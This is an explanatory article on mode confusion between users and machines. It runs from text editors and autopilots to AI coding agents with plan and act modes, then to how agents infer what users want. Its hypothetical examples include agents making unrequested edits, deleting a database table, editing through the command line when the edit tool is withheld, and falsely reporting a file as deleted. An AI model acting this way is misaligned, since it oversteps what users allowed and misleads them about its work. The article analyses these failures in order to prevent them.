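# Mode confusion between users and AI agents about what kind of task is underway

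## Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

Mode confusion is a mismatch between a person and a machine over what kind of activity is under way. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent, "Why is this function so slow?" The agent opens the file, finds a loop that sends the same query to a database hundreds of times, rewrites the function to send it once, runs the tests and reports a large speed-up. The new code is correct, but the programmer wanted an explanation, perhaps because a colleague was already working on that file, and must now review or undo the change. The same behaviour would have been right if the request had been "Make this function faster".

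Mode confusion is much older than AI agents. Psychologists described it in text editors around 1980, and aviation researchers later found a harder version of the problem in airliner cockpits. Most of their vocabulary also applies to coding agents, but it assumes that the machine's mode is a settled fact that a person could in principle look up. That assumption fits coding agents less well.

### What a mode is

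In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler repeats a definition of a mode that he first published in 1981. He defines it as a state of the user interface that persists for some time, belongs to no particular object, and does nothing except "place an interpretation on operator input". Caps lock is a mode by this definition because it stays on until someone presses the key again, isn't attached to a particular word or file, and only affects how the computer reads later keystrokes.

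Tesler was writing about editors, and his last condition is too narrow for other machines. An autopilot's mode affects how it interprets a number the pilot enters, but also determines how the aircraft flies when nobody is touching the controls. To cover both cases, a mode can be defined as a state that determines how a system interprets and acts on the same input. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner in which pilots enter a vertical speed and a flight path angle through the same display. On that display, 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft follows.

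Jef Raskin (2000), in *The Humane Interface*, defined modes partly by the user's attention. According to *Modes*, a page of DePaul University course notes, an interface is modal with respect to a given gesture, such as a keypress or click, when the user's attention is not on the interface's current state and the same gesture can produce different responses depending on that state. So caps lock is a mode for a typist who has forgotten about it while reading from a sheet of paper, but not for one who pressed the key a second ago to write a heading. On this view, nobody can tell from the software alone whether it is modal. This also explains Raskin's fondness for "quasimodes", states that last only while the user holds down a key. *Nonobvious Modes* notes that people easily overlook the small caps lock light on the keyboard and then cannot work out why they are unable to log in.

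Tesler objected to modes partly because of feeling trapped in them. In *The Smalltalk Environment*, Tesler (1981) describes wearing a T-shirt with the words "Don't mode me in" inside a ring of barbed wire. The technical objection was to the order of commands. In NLS, an influential editing system of the 1960s, a user deleting a word typed D for delete and W for word, then pointed at the word. Between the first keystroke and the last, the system waited in a state where keys had special meanings. In Tesler's editor, Gypsy, the user selected the word first and then gave the command, which the editor could carry out at once.

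Even Tesler accepted that some modes are worth having. Picking up a brush in a drawing program starts a mode, and it is a good one if a sign of it appears where the user is almost certain to be looking. The same applies to modes in AI agents, and many users want one in which the agent can only plan.

### Mode errors

The term "mode error" comes from the study of slips, everyday errors in which people do something they did not mean to do. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly a thousand slips. In Norman's account, a person makes a mode error by misclassifying the situation and then doing something that would have been appropriate in the situation they had in mind. Norman took the term from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit"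 into a manuscript while the system was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, then the means of undoing the damage.

Most of Norman's examples involve computers, but in one, a person picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman added that such a slip probably has several causes, since a strong habit can also take over a similar action. In all these cases, the intention, plan and execution are sound, and the only mistake is in reading the situation. This plausibly makes mode errors hard for the person making them to catch, because every step feels correct.

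In his 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman moved the emphasis from the person to the machine. He defined a slip as a case where someone means to do the right thing but something else happens, and he argued that many features of existing systems make such errors more likely. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes his practical lesson about modes as making the system's state clearly available to the user.

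A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, carried out while the system is in another. With caps lock, only the typist can make this error. The programmer with the slow function was not wrong about anything, however. The agent mistook a request for an explanation for a request for an edit, and did the edit competently. Norman's description of the person who misclassifies a situation applies almost unchanged to the agent, a possibility that is rarely considered in the literature on text editors.

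### From remembering a setting to tracking a partner

Operators' work had begun to change before the term "mode error" was well established. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, observed that the people in charge of aircraft, ships and nuclear plants were becoming "more like management than like skilled manipulators of controls". Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, concluded that, given this change, the classic concept of a mode error was inadequate for the new machines.

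Their reasoning starts from the word processor, which does nothing until the user presses a key. Losing track of its mode therefore does no harm until then, and the resulting error is always one of commission, meaning that the user does something wrong. An airliner's flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff through landing, may change mode when a pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or when the pilot is about to put it into an unsafe configuration. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having touched anything. The error may then be one of omission, in which the pilot doesn't know the mode has changed and fails to step in when the automation does something unwanted.

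Other features of the cockpit made this worse. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation, and had to know how each one would fly the aircraft. Mistakes also took longer to notice. A wrong setting in a text editor is apparent at the next keystroke, but a wrong entry in a flight computer may have no visible effect for a long time. Instead of just remembering a setting, pilots had to keep track of automation that acted without their input and seldom indicated that it had.

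Sarter and Woods called the skill this demands mode awareness, the ability of a supervisor to track and anticipate the behaviour of an automated system. The supervisor has to know the current mode, what the system will do next in that mode, and what would make the mode change. Sarter and Woods traced failures of mode awareness to two sources: faulty mental models of how the modes work and interact, and displays that make pilots infer what the automation is doing from scattered indications. They did not think that teaching pilots more facts would correct the faulty mental models. In their simulator work, some pilots could describe the relevant modes correctly afterwards but had failed to use that knowledge while flying.

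Immanuel Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) illustrates the supervisor's position with everyday examples. Someone driving a manual car through heavy traffic is in the loop, while someone who sets the coffee maker's timer and goes to bed is out of it. Both positions are easy, but being on the loop is hard. It would mean supervising the coffee maker all night, ready to take over if it failed to move from one stage to the next. A user who occasionally checks on a long-running coding agent is in roughly that position.

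When supervision fails, the operator usually finds out through an automation surprise, in which an automated system does something unexpected or fails to do something expected. Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how one develops in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. The crew first misunderstands what the automation is set up to do. The cause might be a mode error or an indirect mode transition, which is a mode change that nobody directly commanded. The crew generally discovers the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through its target altitude without levelling off. By then there may be little time to recover.

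Mode confusion therefore differs from automation surprise. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode one party believes is active and the mode that is active or intended. It can last for an hour unnoticed and may do no harm. Automation surprise is the moment when the mismatch is discovered. Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

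Earl Wiener, an early researcher of highly automated cockpits, said the three most common questions in them concerned the automation's current action, the reason for it and its next move. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, which became the title of their best-known paper: how in the world did we get into that mode? Woods and Sarter's later list, paraphrased from what people in aviation told them, includes "What is it doing now?", "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and the remark that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in". Tesler reported that users of text editors often asked how to get *out* of a mode, so they at least knew they were in one.

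One finding from the cockpit is directly relevant to AI agents. Some pilots entered a new flight-path target without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were puzzled when the aircraft did not follow it. Sarter and Woods thought these pilots were communicating with the system as they would with a human crew member, who would understand that a new target is meant to be reached. Woods and Sarter also repeated a joke that defines an "agent" as a program so hard to understand from its interface that people end up treating it as "a quirky, but powerful, person".

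### Four things that can disagree

Users are *supposed* to talk to today's agents as they would to a colleague. Each agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. The model becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, lets it use tools such as a file editor or a command line and returns the results so it can choose a next step. The harness also supplies the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer that the model receives before the user's messages. Many coding tools also offer named settings. The agent may only answer in ask mode, only plan in plan mode, and make changes in agent mode.

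The word "mode" now has to cover several things at once. The *intended mode* is the kind of task the user wants done. The *believed mode* is the one the user thinks is active. The *inferred mode* is the agent's own reading of what the user wants, which it draws from wording and context. It normally settles the agent's *working mode*, the kind of task the agent takes itself to be doing, such as answering, planning, editing or role-playing. The *enforced mode* is the restriction that the harness imposes whatever the agent has inferred, for example by removing the editing tools. When all four agree, nobody has reason to think about modes at all. The main ways in which they come apart look like this:

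| What disagrees | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and inferred | The user asks why a function is slow, and the agent rewrites it. | Unrequested action |
| Intended and inferred | The user writes "Could you rename this variable everywhere?", and the agent explains how to rename variables. | Withheld action |
| Believed and enforced | The user thinks plan mode is on and writes "Take me through the database migration"; agent mode is on, and the agent runs the migration. | Unrequested action |
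| Intended and enforced | The user wants a bug fixed but has left the tool in ask mode. | Withheld action, however well the agent understands |
| Inferred and enforced | The agent concludes that the user wants an edit, finds no editing tool, and changes the file through the command line instead. | A change that the setting should have prevented |
| Believed and inferred | The user thinks a role-play is over and asks for a real file to be deleted; the agent replies in character that the file is gone. | Withheld action that looks like a completed one |

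An unrequested action is the agent's error of acting when the user wanted only an answer, a plan or a discussion. A withheld action is the agent's error of only talking when the user wanted something done. They resemble Sarter and Woods's errors of commission and omission, but those were errors of the human operator, and the omission was a failure to intervene. Unrequested actions are usually more harmful because they can overwrite work or reach other people, while a withheld action tends to mean only that the user has to send another message. The last row of the table is an exception, since a user who believes the file is gone has no reason to ask again.

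A user's false belief about the enforced mode can also lead the agent to misjudge the intended one. Someone who wrongly believes that plan mode is on sees no need to add "but don't change anything yet", and without those words the agent may infer that the user wants changes made now. This error could not arise with a text editor, which drew no conclusions from how its user phrased things.

The main difference from older machines is that an agent's working mode is partly a guess about what the user wants, while an autopilot's mode is a recorded fact. The autopilot's mode is stored in the system's memory, a display can show it, and an investigator may be able to recover it afterwards. Woods and Sarter do describe autoflight systems that change mode partly on their "interpretation of pilot inputs", so the contrast is not absolute. But that interpretation follows rules that engineers wrote, and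 the same input in the same state gives the same result. An agent's enforced mode is also a fact of this kind, since the harness either provides the editing tools or does not. The right working mode can't be looked up in the system, because it depends on what the user wants, and the user may not have decided. Many people who ask why a function is slow would be glad to have it fixed, and some only discover their preference when they see the rewritten file.

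In 1993 Sarter and Woods considered machines that would catch mode errors by comparing the user's actions with the user's intentions. They saw a serious obstacle in that the machine would have to infer the intention and know the wider context, unless each intention allowed only one legal action. Without those abilities, it would have to query almost every input and would interrupt at the wrong times. Language models now supply much of the missing ability, though not reliably. An agent in ask mode can recognize that the user plainly wants an edit and point out that the setting doesn't allow it, which no flight computer of the time could have done. The same ability can also lead the agent to misread a question about speed as a request for an edit.

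## Listing an agent's modes and finding where user and agent can diverge

A designer can find many of these mismatches before anyone uses the agent by listing every mode the system has, every event that moves it from one mode to another, and what the user believes about both. The beliefs are easy to leave out because they appear nowhere in the code. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes their group's earlier attempt to trace a common autopilot error using a formal description of the software. Afterwards, the group thought it also needed a simple model of how the pilot believed the software behaved.

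### Comparing the device with the user's picture of it

The list can conveniently be written as a state machine, which describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. A turnstile, for example, stays locked until someone pays, then stays unlocked until someone walks through. In the 1990s Asaf Degani and collaborators including Michael Shafto, Alex Kirlik and Michael Heymann began using state machines to study mode confusion.

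*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) models the device as one state machine and the user's understanding of it, taken from sources such as training manuals, as another. The two machines start in matching states and run together. Each event in the device also moves the user's machine if the user can perceive it, but some events are invisible to the user and others look alike. In the paper's autopilot example, one event in the pilot's machine stands for five different events in the device's machine.

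The analyst looks for two faults in the combined machine. If the device can make a visible move that the user's machine lacks, the user's picture is wrong. If one event, as the user perceives it, can lead to different outcomes that matter for the task, the user's picture is too coarse to predict what will happen. The user can safely ignore differences that don't matter for the task. For example, someone who only wants the device to end up in a certain state does not need to know the route if every route leads there.

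Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, apply this thinking to a car's cruise control, after an incident in which Degani was the driver. In slow traffic on a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the gas pedal, drove at around 60 for about ten miles, and forgot the cruise control was on. On the exit ramp, Degani lifted off the pedal, expecting the car to slow down before a sharp curve. Just below 40, the cruise control took over, and the car sped into a normally busy intersection that was luckily empty at that hour.

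Andre and Degani describe the car and driver together as having five levels:

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored but disengaged by braking | Controls the speed |
| 4 | Engaged, but overridden with the gas pedal | Holds a higher speed |
| 5 | Engaged and holding the set speed | Idle |

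The driver triggers every transition except the one from level 4 to level 5, which happens automatically when the car slows to the set speed. Degani's car was at level 4, but he was driving as if it were at level 2 or below. Lifting off the pedal at level 2 makes the car keep slowing, but at level 4 the engine starts pulling again when the speed drops to 40. The dashboard switches look identical in both cases, so even a driver who understands cruise control perfectly cannot tell which will happen without remembering a button press from ten miles back. Andre and Degani think no design should depend on that kind of memory. A coding agent has the same flaw if the user can give it permission to edit without asking and nothing on the screen later shows that the permission is still in force.

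Pilots using the autopilot that Degani and colleagues studied also needed more than a good memory. They could still dial in a new target altitude after the aircraft had begun to level off, but whether the autopilot would stop there depended on whether the new target was above or below the altitude at which the levelling-off had begun. No display showed that altitude, and the manufacturer's training material implied a different rule. In one incident report, a crew nearing 27,000 feet was told to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude during the levelling-off, but the aircraft kept climbing, so gently that neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet.

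The same analysis can help designers decide what to display. Degani and colleagues first group the device's states into the few clusters that matter for the task, such as safe and dangerous. They then split a cluster only if pressing the same button in different states within it would have importantly different results. By this test, the user of a coding agent doesn't need to know whether the agent is searching or reading, but does need to know whether the next message could lead it to change a file.

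### Features that tend to cause confusion

It also helps to know which parts of a design deserve suspicion. Nancy Leveson, a researcher in software safety, and several colleagues compiled six categories of design that had historically caused mode confusion. Miller and Potts (1999), in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis*, reproduce the list. The categories come from aviation, but it is not hard to think of a coding agent that would fall foul of each:

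| Design feature | What it means | Possible example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interpretation errors | The same signal can mean different things. | "Done" appears after a finished plan and after finished edits. |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar actions have different effects. | "Yes" starts the work after one question and only records a preference after another. |
| Indirect mode changes | The mode changes without an explicit command. | The agent leaves plan mode when it judges that the user has approved the plan. |
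| Operator authority limits | The system blocks or overrides the operator. | The harness refuses a command that the user asked for. |
| Unintended side effects | An action does something extra that the operator did not expect. | Choosing a different language model also resets the permissions. |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The operator cannot see what the system is doing. | The agent begins to edit and nothing on the screen changes. |

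These features often occur together. Rodriguez and colleagues modelled a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11 airliner's, with many details made up. If the aircraft went too far over the speed limit while descending, the system stopped the descent and levelled off, an indirect mode change. The pilot saw a message about the speed limit, but the mode display did not change. They suggested announcing when the descent stopped and restarted, which would make the indirect change easier to notice without removing it. They also found that two messages were inconsistent. "ADD DRAG" meant the pilot had to apply the speed brakes, while "REDUCE DRAG" required nothing, because the system would add thrust by itself if the speed kept falling.

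A feature on the list deserves a closer look, but it may not be a defect. An autopilot has to change mode by itself to level off at a chosen altitude, which is much of its purpose. Leveson later co-wrote *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), which takes a broader approach. It adapts a general method of hazard analysis that considers people, software and organizations together.

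People are also worse at listing transitions than they might expect. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, examined a mode called Roll. In their example, pilots never select Roll directly, and it becomes active by default when another mode ends. They started with 19 known ways into it and used software to try to prove there were no others. The failed proof exposed two more. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to list them all unaided. A coding agent's default mode probably deserves the same analysis, since it may return after a crash, an update or a resumed session without anyone choosing it.

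For each transition, the list should also include the mistakes a user can make. The AAA Foundation's *Drivers Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* proposes this for adaptive cruise control, where at every transition the driver may give the wrong input or fail to give the right one. Such slips are common even among professionals. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73% had at some time selected a wrong mode by mistake.

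### The autopilot that did not level off

Running two state machines together by hand is feasible for a cruise control but tedious for anything much larger. Rushby (2002) automated this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. In model checking, software explores every state that a described system can reach. If it finds one that breaks a stated rule, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

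Rushby's test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen altitude. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet that the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode by itself, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, and because altitude capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

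As the aircraft flew through its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft stopped climbing at about 5,500 feet. Altitude capture had armed but then disarmed itself, and the only sign was that the letters ALT disappeared from a small window on the display. According to the outline in *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot had looked at the mode display just before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changed during the reach.

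Rushby described the autopilot with just two variables: its current climb or hold mode, and whether capture was armed. The pilot's mental model was simpler still. In it, capture is either on or off. The pilot turns it on with a button, and it goes off when the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot presses the button again. This model omits the levelling-off mode altogether, which Rushby did not consider a fault, since a good mental model leaves out whatever the operator doesn't need. The rule for the checker was that the two descriptions must always agree about whether the aircraft is going to level off:

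*capture is on in the pilot's mind* if and only if *(capture is armed, or the autopilot is in its levelling-off mode)*

The checker found a violation in about a quarter of a second, and it matches what happened in the simulator. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target, and the pilot selects vertical speed. The pilot believes capture is still on, but the autopilot will climb indefinitely.

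Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot was actually holding the target altitude. Rushby made the change and ran the checker again. The original surprise was gone, but pressing the altitude-hold button partway through a climb now disarmed capture, which did not match the pilot's mental model. Rushby undid that part of the change and ran the checker a third time. It found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off, the pilot would think capture was off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. When Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, the checker found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

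Keeping capture armed for longer therefore removed the accident-prone sequence, but the design needed two further adjustments before it had no known surprises. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the system. Still, even in this very small system, Rushby's checker found a side effect that they had not reported from their analysis by hand.

Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could flip the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. As expected, errors appeared everywhere. Rushby then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each of the pilot's own actions, which Rushby considered the only times it mattered.

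Rushby said he had no idea whether this description matched the real autopilot, since his purpose was to demonstrate a technique. The pilot in the model is also simplified, with no limits on attention and no trouble recalling the right mental model for the situation.

### A coding agent with Plan and Act modes

The same exercise works for a hypothetical coding agent with two modes, Plan and Act. The harness provides tools that can change things only in Act mode. The user can switch modes with a toggle, but the harness also switches from Plan to Act when the agent reports that the user has approved the plan. The user knows about the toggle but believes nothing else changes the mode. Users of real coding tools have also seen planning turn into action unexpectedly.

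Only two events matter here: the user presses the toggle, or the user makes a remark that the agent counts as approval. The rule is that the device's mode and the mode in the user's mind must be the same. With two possibilities for each, there are four combined states, and every result can be written out:

| Device / user | After the toggle | After a remark that counts as approval |
|---|---|---|
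| Plan / Plan | Act / Act | **Act / Plan** |
| Act / Act | Plan / Plan | Act / Act |
| **Act / Plan** | **Plan / Act** | **Act / Plan** |
| **Plan / Act** | **Act / Plan** | Act / Act |

The states in bold break the rule, and a single remark can lead from the start to one of them. Suppose the user asks for a plan to move customer records to a new database. The agent presents the first few steps, and the user writes "Looks good so far", meaning "carry on planning". The agent counts this as approval, and the harness switches to Act. The user, who thinks they are still in Plan, adds the next step, "Then delete the old customer table", and the agent deletes it. This is a mode error because the user's sentence made sense as part of a plan.

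The agent should infer from the words "so far" that the user isn't finished, and a good language model usually would. But for this analysis, the state is reachable if the agent can ever get this wrong, however rarely.

The table also shows that pressing a toggle cannot correct a mismatch. Suppose the user in the Act / Plan state decides that planning is over and presses the toggle to begin. The device goes to Plan, and the user now believes it is in Act. Further presses will not help, because each one reverses both the device's mode and the user's belief about it. Separate buttons for Plan and Act would not prevent the original mismatch, but pressing either one would correct it by putting the device in a definite mode.

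If the second route is removed so that only the toggle changes the mode, the design passes the check, but only for a user with the beliefs assumed above. "Looks good so far" no longer changes the mode, and the two bad states become unreachable. Another user may believe that writing "Go ahead" starts the work, as it would with a colleague. That person writes it and comes back later to find the agent still in Plan. The agent has only withheld an action, but its mode still doesn't match what the user believed. A designer should therefore run the check with more than one plausible user.

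Another repair keeps the approval route but adds a question. When the agent infers that the user has approved the plan, the harness asks "Start making changes?" and switches only if the answer is yes. This can fail in a new way if the harness accepts a typed "yes". Suppose the user ignores the question and keeps discussing the plan. The agent later asks whether the plan should also cover the tests, and the user types "Yes". The harness treats this as the answer to its earlier question and switches to Act, while the user still believes the device is in Plan.

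If the agent accepts only a click on a button marked "Start editing" as the answer, it can't mistake a message about something else for that answer. The original user then never reaches a state that breaks the rule. The user who writes "Go ahead" sees the question immediately and learns that work has not started, unless they have already left. This is probably the better of the two repairs, though it requires an extra click.

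Rushby's solution for the forgetful pilot, a light that the operator consults before acting, would not be enough here by itself, because it only ensures that the operator's belief about the mode is correct when the operator acts. An agent that has just entered Act can start editing before the user types another word, so the user may look at the light too late. With an agent, the user's belief must also be correct whenever the agent is about to change something.

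### Listing the modes of a conversation

Plan and Act are easy to list because a programmer created and named them. Conversations have no predefined list of modes, but researchers who simulate users have had to write something like one. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates training conversations in which a language model plays a user with a written background and changing goals, beliefs and moods. At each turn, a controller chooses the simulated user's behavior from 14 modes and two fallback modes. The 14 come from an existing classification, the Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions, and fall into six families: information seeking, information processing, procedural guidance, content creation, social interaction and metaconversation (talk about the conversation itself).

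Delegation, meaning how much the user hands over to the assistant, is a separate scale. The controller gives the simulated user more guidance about how to behave at later turns and when the user is delegating more. For a coding agent, it is useful to cross the six families with this scale. The examples here are invented:

| Family | Little delegated | Much delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | "Which file sets the timeout?" | "Find out why the build fails." |
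| Information processing | "Is this summary accurate?" | "Sort all of last week's errors by cause." |
| Procedural guidance | "How do I undo a commit?" | "Talk me through it and run the commands as we go." |
| Content creation | "Suggest a name for this function." | "Write the release notes and publish them." |
| Social interaction | "That took me all day!" | "Play a job interviewer until I say stop." |
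| Metaconversation | "Shorter answers, please." | "Stop asking me before every change." |

These are the user's modes, and the agent's own list has to specify what it will do in response to each. The family alone doesn't determine the response. "How do I undo a commit?" and "Talk me through it and run the commands as we go" both request procedural guidance, but only the second permits the agent to change anything. Even heavy delegation, such as "Find out why the build fails", may not include permission to edit. The last row matters most for mode confusion, because "Stop asking me before every change" is itself a mode change, made in ordinary language. "Looks good so far" arguably belongs to the same family, and the problem in the Plan and Act example came entirely from reading it as a command.

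In the simulation, the user's mode is always known because the controller chose it. Wang and colleagues caution that the variables they assign to the user's mind are simulator settings and do not measure any real person's mental state. A real user's mode isn't labeled, so the agent has to infer it.

### How much of the method survives

Leveson and colleagues define modes as "mutually exclusive" sets of behaviour, but the modes of a conversation can overlap. "Explain what this function does and fix anything obviously wrong" asks for both an answer and an edit, and an agent can play a job interviewer while it reads the user's real code. An analyst can largely get around this by treating each combination as its own mode. Ten activities that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, which is well within the range of model checkers. Rushby mentions that they were routinely examining tens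 of millions of states by 2002.

Vague borders between modes are more troublesome. "Tidy this up a bit" could mean fixing the spacing, renaming some variables or restructuring the file, and no single event marks the change from tidying to rewriting. The user may also be unsure which mode the agent is in, for example suspecting that it has started editing but not knowing. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* presents one way to handle this uncertainty, using a statistical model of the beliefs people may hold about which mode a semi-automated vehicle is in.

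Degani and colleagues also assume that the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same response. Even a conventional specification can break this rule. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 23 transitions that did so in one specification, all caused by three ambiguities. A language model is much less predictable, since it may treat "Looks good so far" as approval in one conversation and not in the next. An analyst cannot look up the model's interpretation in the harness's code. The analyst can ask the agent what it is doing, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what the agent does next.

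The analyst can partly get around this, as in the Plan and Act example, by allowing for either reading of a remark instead of predicting which one the agent will choose. Rushby's description of the autopilot was similarly loose, and even allowed physically impossible sequences of events. Such looseness is safe for rules of the form "this must never happen", because if a description that allows too much contains no violation, neither does the real system. But the method works only if something in the system does not depend on the agent's reading. If any message can be read in any way, and every reading can change what the agent is able to do, then every mismatch is reachable and the analyst learns nothing useful from the checker.

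The method therefore works for enforced modes but mostly fails for inferred ones. The harness is ordinary software with a limited number of settings and permissions, and fixed rules for changing them. A designer can list all of these, provided the list classifies tools by what they can do rather than by name, since an unrestricted command line can also edit files. The designer can then let the agent's reading of the user vary freely in the model and check that no reading, however mistaken, can by itself unlock a harmful action. The repair passes this check if it uses the "Start editing" button, but not if it accepts a typed "yes".

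For inferred modes, the list is still a good source of test cases, such as the same request phrased with more and less delegation. It can't establish that the agent will tell the modes apart, and finding out what real users believe requires tests with users.

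## Inferring which kind of task the user wants

Before acting on a message, an agent has to decide whether the user wants an answer, a plan, a change or something else. The wording helps, but the same sentence can express different wishes. "Can you fix this?" is phrased as a question, yet almost everyone who types it wants the thing fixed.

### Questions that are also requests

In *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle explained how a hearer could recognize a request phrased as a question. A dinner guest who says "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the hearer's ability and, by doing so, requests the salt. The hearer assumes the guest has some reason for speaking. The guest obviously knows the hearer can pass the salt, so the question alone would be pointless. But a request only makes sense if the hearer can carry it out, so asking about that ability is a natural way to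 hint at a request. At a dinner table, the guest most likely wants the salt. Few people go through these steps consciously, because "Can you...?" has become a standard way to ask for things.

Unlike the dinner guest, users of a coding agent often don't already know the answer to their question. Someone who writes "Can you fix this?" about a crash in another company's software may be asking whether a fix is possible. The programmer who asked why a function was slow is a harder case, because "why" is not a standard way to make a request, but people do use it as one. For example, "Why is the window open?" often means that the speaker is cold and wants it closed.

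Interpreting requests literally can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, warns that a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if they wanted Claude to make the changes. It recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. This advice helps users who have read the guide, but most users will keep writing as they would to a colleague.

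Users also often ask for more than one thing in a single message. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions with coding assistants, found more than one intent in 29.87% of messages. Developers who asked for a code review often asked for a modification in the same message or described something going wrong. One review request was "Is the current implementation correct in this form?" A developer who asks this may want a yes or no, a list of faults, or the faults corrected.

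*Interview Mode vs. Task Mode*, a blog post about agent design, lists cues that could help an agent infer what the user wants. A user who names a particular file or database table has probably decided what to do, while one who wants "a thing to track my reading" probably hasn't. "Add", "rename" and "deploy" suggest that the user wants action, and "how should I" suggests that they are still deliberating. The post also treats a pasted error message as a near-certain sign that the user wants something done. That seems too strong, because people also paste error messages to find out what they mean.

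Some evidence should outweigh any cue in the wording of the user's message. If the user has told the agent never to edit without approval, the agent should not start an edit just because a message sounds like a command, unless the message gives that approval. In the Plan Mode of OpenAI's Codex, the user's tone does not change the mode.

### What people usually want

When the wording is ambiguous, the agent can guess from what people generally want. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking either. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that in 2025, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing.

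These shares differ between work and other settings. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, doing accounts for 56% of work messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, and that asking is still the largest category outside work.

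What users want from AI also changes over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over about three years, the share of conversations that delegated a task did not grow, while the share of expressing rose from a few percent to about 20% or more in all four countries. The participants did paid online micro-work, so they don't represent their countries' populations. Still, the rise of expressing matters for an agent that considers only answers and edits, because a user who writes "This file has ruined my week" may want neither.

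These figures don't apply directly to coding agents. OpenAI classifies drafting an email as "doing", although the draft changes nothing outside the chat. The Signals data also exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The most common specific intent was to understand existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts. Operations in git, the version-control system, accounted for 12.6%, and new code and debugging for 12.1% each. An agent that treats every message as a request for code would therefore often be wrong. But 31.5% of prompts fell into a broad "other" category, and a language model assigned the labels from the text of each prompt alone, so it had less context for interpreting ambiguous prompts than the coding agent had.

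A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the starting odds matter. Suppose 40% of users at a given point in a session want a change, and that they are a quarter as likely as the other users to ask a "why" question. A "why" question then lowers the odds that the user wants a change from 40 to 60 to 10 to 60, a probability of about 14%. If the user has spent an hour asking for one fix after another and the starting probability is 80%, the same question lowers it only to 50%. A sensible agent could therefore treat the same words differently in the two sessions, and the user might not see why.

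### The defaults that developers write

Developers can tell an agent what to do when the user's intent remains unclear. Anthropic's guide offers two opposite system prompt snippets. One tells Claude to implement changes by default and, when intent is unclear, to "infer the most useful likely action and proceed". The other tells it not to change files unless clearly instructed, and to respond to ambiguity with information, research and recommendations.

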